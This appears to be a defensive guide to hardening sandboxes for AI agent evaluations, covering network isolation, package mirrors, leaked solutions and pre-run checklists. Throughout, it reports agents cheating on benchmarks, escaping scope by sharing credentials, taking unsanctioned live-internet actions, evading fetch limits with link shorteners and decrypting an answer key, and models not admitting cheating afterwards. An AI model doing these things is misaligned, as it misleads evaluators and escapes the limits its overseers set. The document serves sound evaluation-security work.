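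Testers can keep some safeguards, however. A filter that refuses to discuss attacks would ruin a cyber evaluation, but testers could still tell the agent which machines are in scope and give it a tool for reporting flaws in the sandbox. Some of Siren's rules would need rewording, because many hacking exercises require an agent to find and use a password that nobody gave it. Automatic review would also have to allow attacks on the practice targets and block them elsewhere.

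### Low rates over many runs

Even a small tendency produces incidents if there are enough runs. Let *n* be the number of runs, *q* the share of runs in which a way out exists, and *p* the chance that an agent misuses it. The expected number of incidents is then

*E* = *n* × *q* × *p*

Hardening the environment lowers *q*, the share of runs with a way out, while clear rules and solvable tasks lower *p*, the share of those runs in which the agent misuses it. If 1% of 100,000 runs have a way out and agents misuse it in 0.6% of those, a tester should expect six incidents. Reducing either rate tenfold brings the expected number below one.

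Siren's results of no misuse in 1,700 scenarios don't rule out incidents either. If each model ran each scenario once, they are statistically compatible with a true misuse rate of up to about 0.18%, or up to about 18 incidents in 10,000 runs with a way out.

A single wrong setting can open the network for every run of an exercise, as happened in the tests that Irregular built, so flaws also don't occur independently in each run. In that case, *q* rises from zero to one. At a misuse rate of 0.6%, an incident is more likely than not after 116 runs with the network open. The agents may not act independently either. At OpenAI, one agent posted working credentials on the message board and others used them, so the first success made later ones more likely.

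## What hardening costs an evaluation, and what an environment should contain

Hardening an environment can change an agent's score as well as its opportunities to misbehave. If a tester removes a library that the agent would have used in real work, the score may understate what the model can do. If the tester leaves the network open, the agent may find a published answer and get a score that overstates the model's ability.

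Which error is worse depends on the purpose of the test. A company that underestimates a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks might release it with too few safeguards. For a buyer comparing coding agents, an inflated score is usually the bigger problem.

### Answers in the version history and on the web

Many coding benchmarks reuse old bugs. SWE-bench, one of the best known, gives an agent a real open-source project as it stood before somebody fixed a bug, then runs tests on the agent's repair. The original fix is still on the public web and in newer releases of the software, and for a time it was also in some of the containers.

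NIST recounts that SWE-bench's images included commits (recorded changes to the project) from after the bug, and that users of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used selection of its tasks, found agents searching them. The maintainers have since removed the later commits from their images and did more clean-up in early 2026. Deleting the version control program would have been a weaker fix, because the history is stored in ordinary files that an agent can decode with a script. Once the later commits are gone, the agent can safely keep the program.

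In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain measured how much such leaks affect scores. Jain works for Cursor, which makes a code editor and a coding model, Composer 2.5. Cursor built a strict harness that replaces the project's history with a single commit before the agent starts and restores the history for scoring. The harness also blocks network access, except through a proxy that lets agents install packages from approved registries. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved.

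| Benchmark | Model | Standard harness | Strict harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% |

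The change also reversed a ranking on SWE-bench Multilingual, where Composer 2.5 beat Claude Opus 4.6 by about 3 points in the standard harness but lost by more than 4 in the strict one.

Opus 4.6 lost less than a point on either benchmark, which is evidence that the larger falls came from losing answers rather than legitimate help such as online documentation. Cursor also had an AI model review 731 of Opus 4.8's runs on SWE-bench Pro. Opus 4.8 found the fix on the web in 57% of them and in the version history in 9%.

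According to the same review, 63% of Opus 4.8's successful repairs copied a known fix. If the model couldn't have made those repairs any other way, its score would have fallen from 87% to about 32%. It fell only to 73%, so the model could evidently solve most of those bugs without copying. The standard score overstated its ability, but by much less than the amount of copying suggests.

Cursor has an interest in these results because it promotes its private benchmark as an alternative. But its own model's score fell the most on SWE-bench Pro, which makes the study more credible. Jain notes that the size of the gaps depends on the prompt, and that agents tried to find answers more often when told not to stop working. Siren's results similarly showed that asking agents to search thoroughly made them more likely to look outside the sandbox.

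A preinstalled utility can also reveal that a task's solution already exists. One task used a 2019 bug in jq, a program for processing structured data, but the image contained a later version of jq that already had the fix. The agent couldn't reproduce the bug, concluded that someone had already solved it, and became more inclined to search for the solution. Testers therefore need to check the versions of the programs in an image as well as their names.

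### What government testers found

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body within NIST that tests AI models, searched its past evaluation records for cheating and published the results in late 2025. Hamin and Edelman call it solution contamination when an agent obtains information that improperly reveals the answer. Agents succeeded this way in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and at least 0.1% of runs on SWE-bench Verified.

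CAISI's rates are far lower than Jain's. The benchmarks and models differed, so the difference doesn't establish a trend. Still, a tester who left the network open because of CAISI's figures would have badly misjudged Opus 4.8.

For someone building an image, how agents reached the answers is more useful to know than how often they did. CAISI found that OpenAI's o3 used a package manager to install the newest version of the library it was supposed to repair, and then read the corrected code. Other agents found the answer to a Cybench puzzle in a configuration file accidentally left accessible. According to CAISI, OpenAI has also described solution files left behind in test environments. Removing every network client would not remove answers left in such files.

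In July 2026, UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model in its analysis sometimes tried to cheat on cyber tasks. Common methods included searching the web for solutions and attacking systems that weren't the target. The institute found no clear relationship between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat. Jain found larger gaps for newer Claude models, but generally smaller ones for GPT models. Both results are compatible with AISI's view that training methods strongly affect cheating.

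Asking the agent afterwards whether it cheated is not a reliable check. The models in AISI's analysis didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Testers need to read the transcripts, or have another model read them, even after cleaning the container image.

### Memory limits change scores too

Container settings can affect a score even when the tools and the network stay the same. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same Claude model and harness under six resource settings. The strictest setting killed a container as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended allowance, and the loosest had no limit. The model scored 6 percentage points higher with no limit than under the strictest setting.

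Up to about three times the recommended allowance, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes, and scores changed no more than chance could explain. Above that level, agents could succeed with methods that needed the extra resources, such as installing large packages or running demanding tests. In one statistical task, some models began by installing a full set of data-science packages and ran out of memory before writing any of the solution, while others wrote the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library.

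Missing packages probably favour lean approaches, as tight memory limits do. A tester who compares a full image with a minimal one should keep the resource limits identical, or they may attribute a memory failure to the image. The effect of memory varies by benchmark, and on SWE-bench five times as much memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

Anthropic recommends giving each container a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher limit at which the system stops it. It also advises being sceptical of differences under 3 points between published scores unless the set-ups match. Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set the time, processor and memory limits in version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

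### How evaluators now set up their tests

The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit offers three ways to run an environment. Docker Compose is the easiest to start with and handles tasks that need several containers. The Kubernetes plugin runs more complex environments and starts or stops containers as demand changes. The Proxmox plugin uses virtual machines for high-risk evaluations. UK AISI also publishes a protocol to help testers choose a level of isolation for each evaluation, and it helped CAISI adopt the toolkit, along with the evaluation organisation METR and the AI testing company Apollo Research.

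In the test described in UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. The institute had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools for their task.

A minimal image that lacks the necessary tools creates pressure to open the network, and an agent can do far more harm through an open network than with a few extra programs in a sealed machine. So for most tasks, it is better to install the tools in advance. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default.

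On August 31, 2026, Anthropic published requirements for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards:

- The agent runs in a hardened sandbox without internet access. The only outside connection goes to the model's programming interface, and the keys for it stay outside the sandbox.
- Before the evaluation, the model being tested looks for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration and then tries to escape. People supervise this trial closely, the sandbox is offline, and the model has instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.
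- The tester confirms that every task is solvable.
- The prompt states the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and not as claims about the environment.
- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the agent leaves the permitted scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run.

Anthropic may make exceptions for evaluations that need the internet, after checking with the tester whether they can reliably detect and stop out-of-scope actions. It has adopted the same practices internally.

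In October, Anthropic went further and cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the behaviour behind this decision. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. It had also used link-shortening services to evade limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world impact and considers them much less serious than the earlier break-ins.

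CAISI runs coding evaluations fully offline but lets agents in cyber evaluations install packages and visit specific approved sites, according to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. It adopted this policy before the incidents of 2026. Testers who can supply the packages in advance now have good reason to prefer Anthropic's stricter rule for both kinds of evaluation.

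### Specifications for three evaluations

The following specifications assume that the harness stays outside, each run gets a fresh microVM, and the network denies all connections except those listed.

#### Repairing a code repository

The agent receives the project as it stood before the fix, along with the libraries and build tools it needs, in versions from the same period. It has no network connection. Real engineers often consult a project's history, so the tester can keep the earlier commits if all the later ones are gone. If the tester can't be sure they are, it is safer to replace the history with a single fresh commit. The scoring tests stay outside the container until the agent has finished.

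#### A cyber exercise

The agent may need root, debuggers, scanners and a compiler, and the tester can install all of them because the microVM contains nothing else of value. An internal network connects the agent to the practice machines, none of which has a route to the outside.

CAISI saw agents use FactorDB, an online database of factored numbers, for cryptography puzzles. A tester who wants to allow this can offer a small service that accepts a number and returns its factors, which is much narrower than giving the agent access to the website.

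#### Web research

An agent that only has to find and read information can use functions for searching and reading pages, so its container doesn't need a shell. A service outside the container returns pages from a recorded collection. It accepts no form submissions, holds no tokens or payment details, and checks the final address of every link, so a shortened link can't get around its rules.

The service also has to exclude pages that reveal the benchmark's answers. Scale AI, an AI data and evaluation company, found that models looked up benchmark answers online and scored lower when it blocked Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks. pkm-wiki's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* summarises a similar investigation by Anthropic. BrowseComp tests whether agents can find obscure facts on the web. In 11 of 1,266 problems, Claude Opus 4.6 took its answer from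 benchmark materials. In nine of these, the answer had leaked in places such as papers and blog posts. In the other two, the model worked out which benchmark it was taking, found the encrypted answer key and decrypted it.

When Anthropic blocked the pages that leaked answers and reran the 11 problems, the model still solved eight, and its overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Using a recorded collection of pages may limit the evaluation more, because an agent that searches in unusual places can find only what the tester saved. If that would defeat the purpose of the test, the service could fetch live pages under the same rules, with a person ready to stop the run.

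The next table applies these choices to the classes of utility in the earlier table.

| Class of utility | Repairing a repository | Cyber exercise | Web research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shells and script interpreters | Keep: the agent writes and tests code with them | Keep: the agent needs them to write exploits | Remove: the search and reading functions cover the task |
| Compilers | Keep if the project needs one; otherwise remove | Keep: some exploits need compiling | Remove: the agent builds nothing |
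| File viewers, editors and archivers | Keep: the agent reads and changes many files | Keep: the agent examines files from its targets | Replace with a service that turns documents into text |
| Version control | Keep: it helps the agent track changes, and the history has no later commits | Keep if the exercise includes source code, with the same limit on history | Remove: the agent changes no code |
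| Package managers | Keep: the agent can install from a fixed local collection | Keep: different attacks need different libraries, also from a fixed collection | Remove: the agent installs nothing |
| Network clients | Keep: the agent may need to test a server inside its own container | Keep: the agent has to contact the practice machines | Replace with the page-reading service, which can enforce rules |
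| Browsers | Remove, unless the project is a website that the agent must view locally | Keep if a target is a website | Replace with the search and page-reading service |
| Remote-login programs | Remove: there is no other machine to use | Keep: moving between practice machines may be part of the exercise | Remove: the agent administers nothing |
| Privilege-switching and other privileged programs | Remove: the tester completes the set-up first | Keep only if the exercise tests escalation; otherwise start the agent with the rights it needs | Remove: the agent needs no extra rights |
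| Schedulers and service managers | Remove, unless the project's tests depend on them | Keep on practice machines that need them, but not on the agent's | Remove: no jobs run in the container |
| Container-service clients | Replace with a separate service inside the microVM if the tests start containers; otherwise remove | Replace with a practice service, which can't control the host | Remove: the agent starts no containers |
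| Cloud providers' clients | Replace with a simulated service if the tests need one; otherwise remove | Replace with a simulated cloud and credentials that work nowhere else | Remove: they might find real credentials |
| Disk and device tools | Remove: source code needs no device access | Keep for exercises on copied disks, without access to host devices | Remove: the agent uses no devices |

### Fixed packages or a live mirror

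Package installation is the hardest of these choices because testers can't foresee every library an agent will try to use. CAISI found that installing packages was the most common use of the internet in its evaluations.

A fixed collection of packages gives every model the same versions in every run. The agent needs no connection to a package server, so there is no server for it to attack. However, an agent may fail because its preferred library is missing, even though it would have succeeded on a normal computer.

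A live mirror can supply libraries that nobody expected to need, and it keeps images smaller. But its contents change, so two runs a month apart may not be comparable. It can also provide a newer release that contains the fix, as it did for o3. Cursor's strict harness may have allowed this too, unless its proxy also restricted versions. If the mirror can contact the internet, an agent may be able to escape through it, as happened at OpenAI.

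For most evaluations, a fixed collection of packages is the better choice, provided it covers several common approaches to the task and not only the tester's own. The tester can keep it in a read-only folder in the image and configure the package manager to install from there.

Trial runs with different models will show which packages are missing. The tester records each failed request for a package, adds the packages that were reasonable to request, in versions from before the fix, and repeats the trial. If a request fails during the real evaluation and the agent then fails the task, the score may be too low. CAISI likewise plans to keep monitoring what agents try to reach online.

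Some tasks need a package server, such as those that test whether an agent can find and apply updates. For these tasks, the tester can give each run its own read-only server, with the approved packages already loaded and no outside connection. A mirror that fetches packages on demand is justified only if the evaluation depends on software the tester can't collect in advance.

Testers should publish these choices with their scores. CAISI ran SWE-bench Verified with internet access and learned only by reading other evaluators' transcripts that they were running it without access.

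### What to confirm before the agent starts

The website AI Engineer recommends writing a sandbox's requirements as enforceable claims, each with the evidence needed to confirm it. For example, a claim about what may enter the sandbox needs a record of the exact image and the directories actually mounted.

Aident AI's *How to Test AI Agent Sandbox Network Isolation* warns that one failed connection command doesn't prove isolation. In a minimal image especially, the command may fail only because the network client is missing, even though the route is open. The tester should check the network rules directly and use a test program known to work on an approved connection.

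Before the agent starts, the operator should confirm that:

1. The agent's container, the practice machines and the supporting services have only the connections in the specification. This includes DNS and the cloud provider's metadata service.
2. Every approved connection works, so the agent has no need to look for another.
3. The running environment matches the one the tester reviewed, including its image digest, mounted directories, user account and Linux capabilities.
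4. No program gives the agent rights beyond the specification, and no control socket or host device is within its reach.
5. Real keys, tokens and passwords are outside the environment. Any credentials that belong to the exercise work only there.
6. The files contain no later commits, newer releases of the software under repair, scoring tests or solutions.
7. The task has a solution by the intended route, in this exact image and within its time and memory limits. When researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks, some leading models cheated in most cases, according to NIST.
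8. The prompt states the scope accurately, and the network rules and monitor enforce the same scope.
9. An alert from the monitor reaches a person who can end the run, and ending it also stops any programs the agent has started.
10. Nothing from an earlier run remains in the container or in a service that several runs share.

A script can check most of these properties. Anthropic requires testers to verify the isolation settings before every evaluation. The checks on files and solutions need repeating whenever the image or the task changes.
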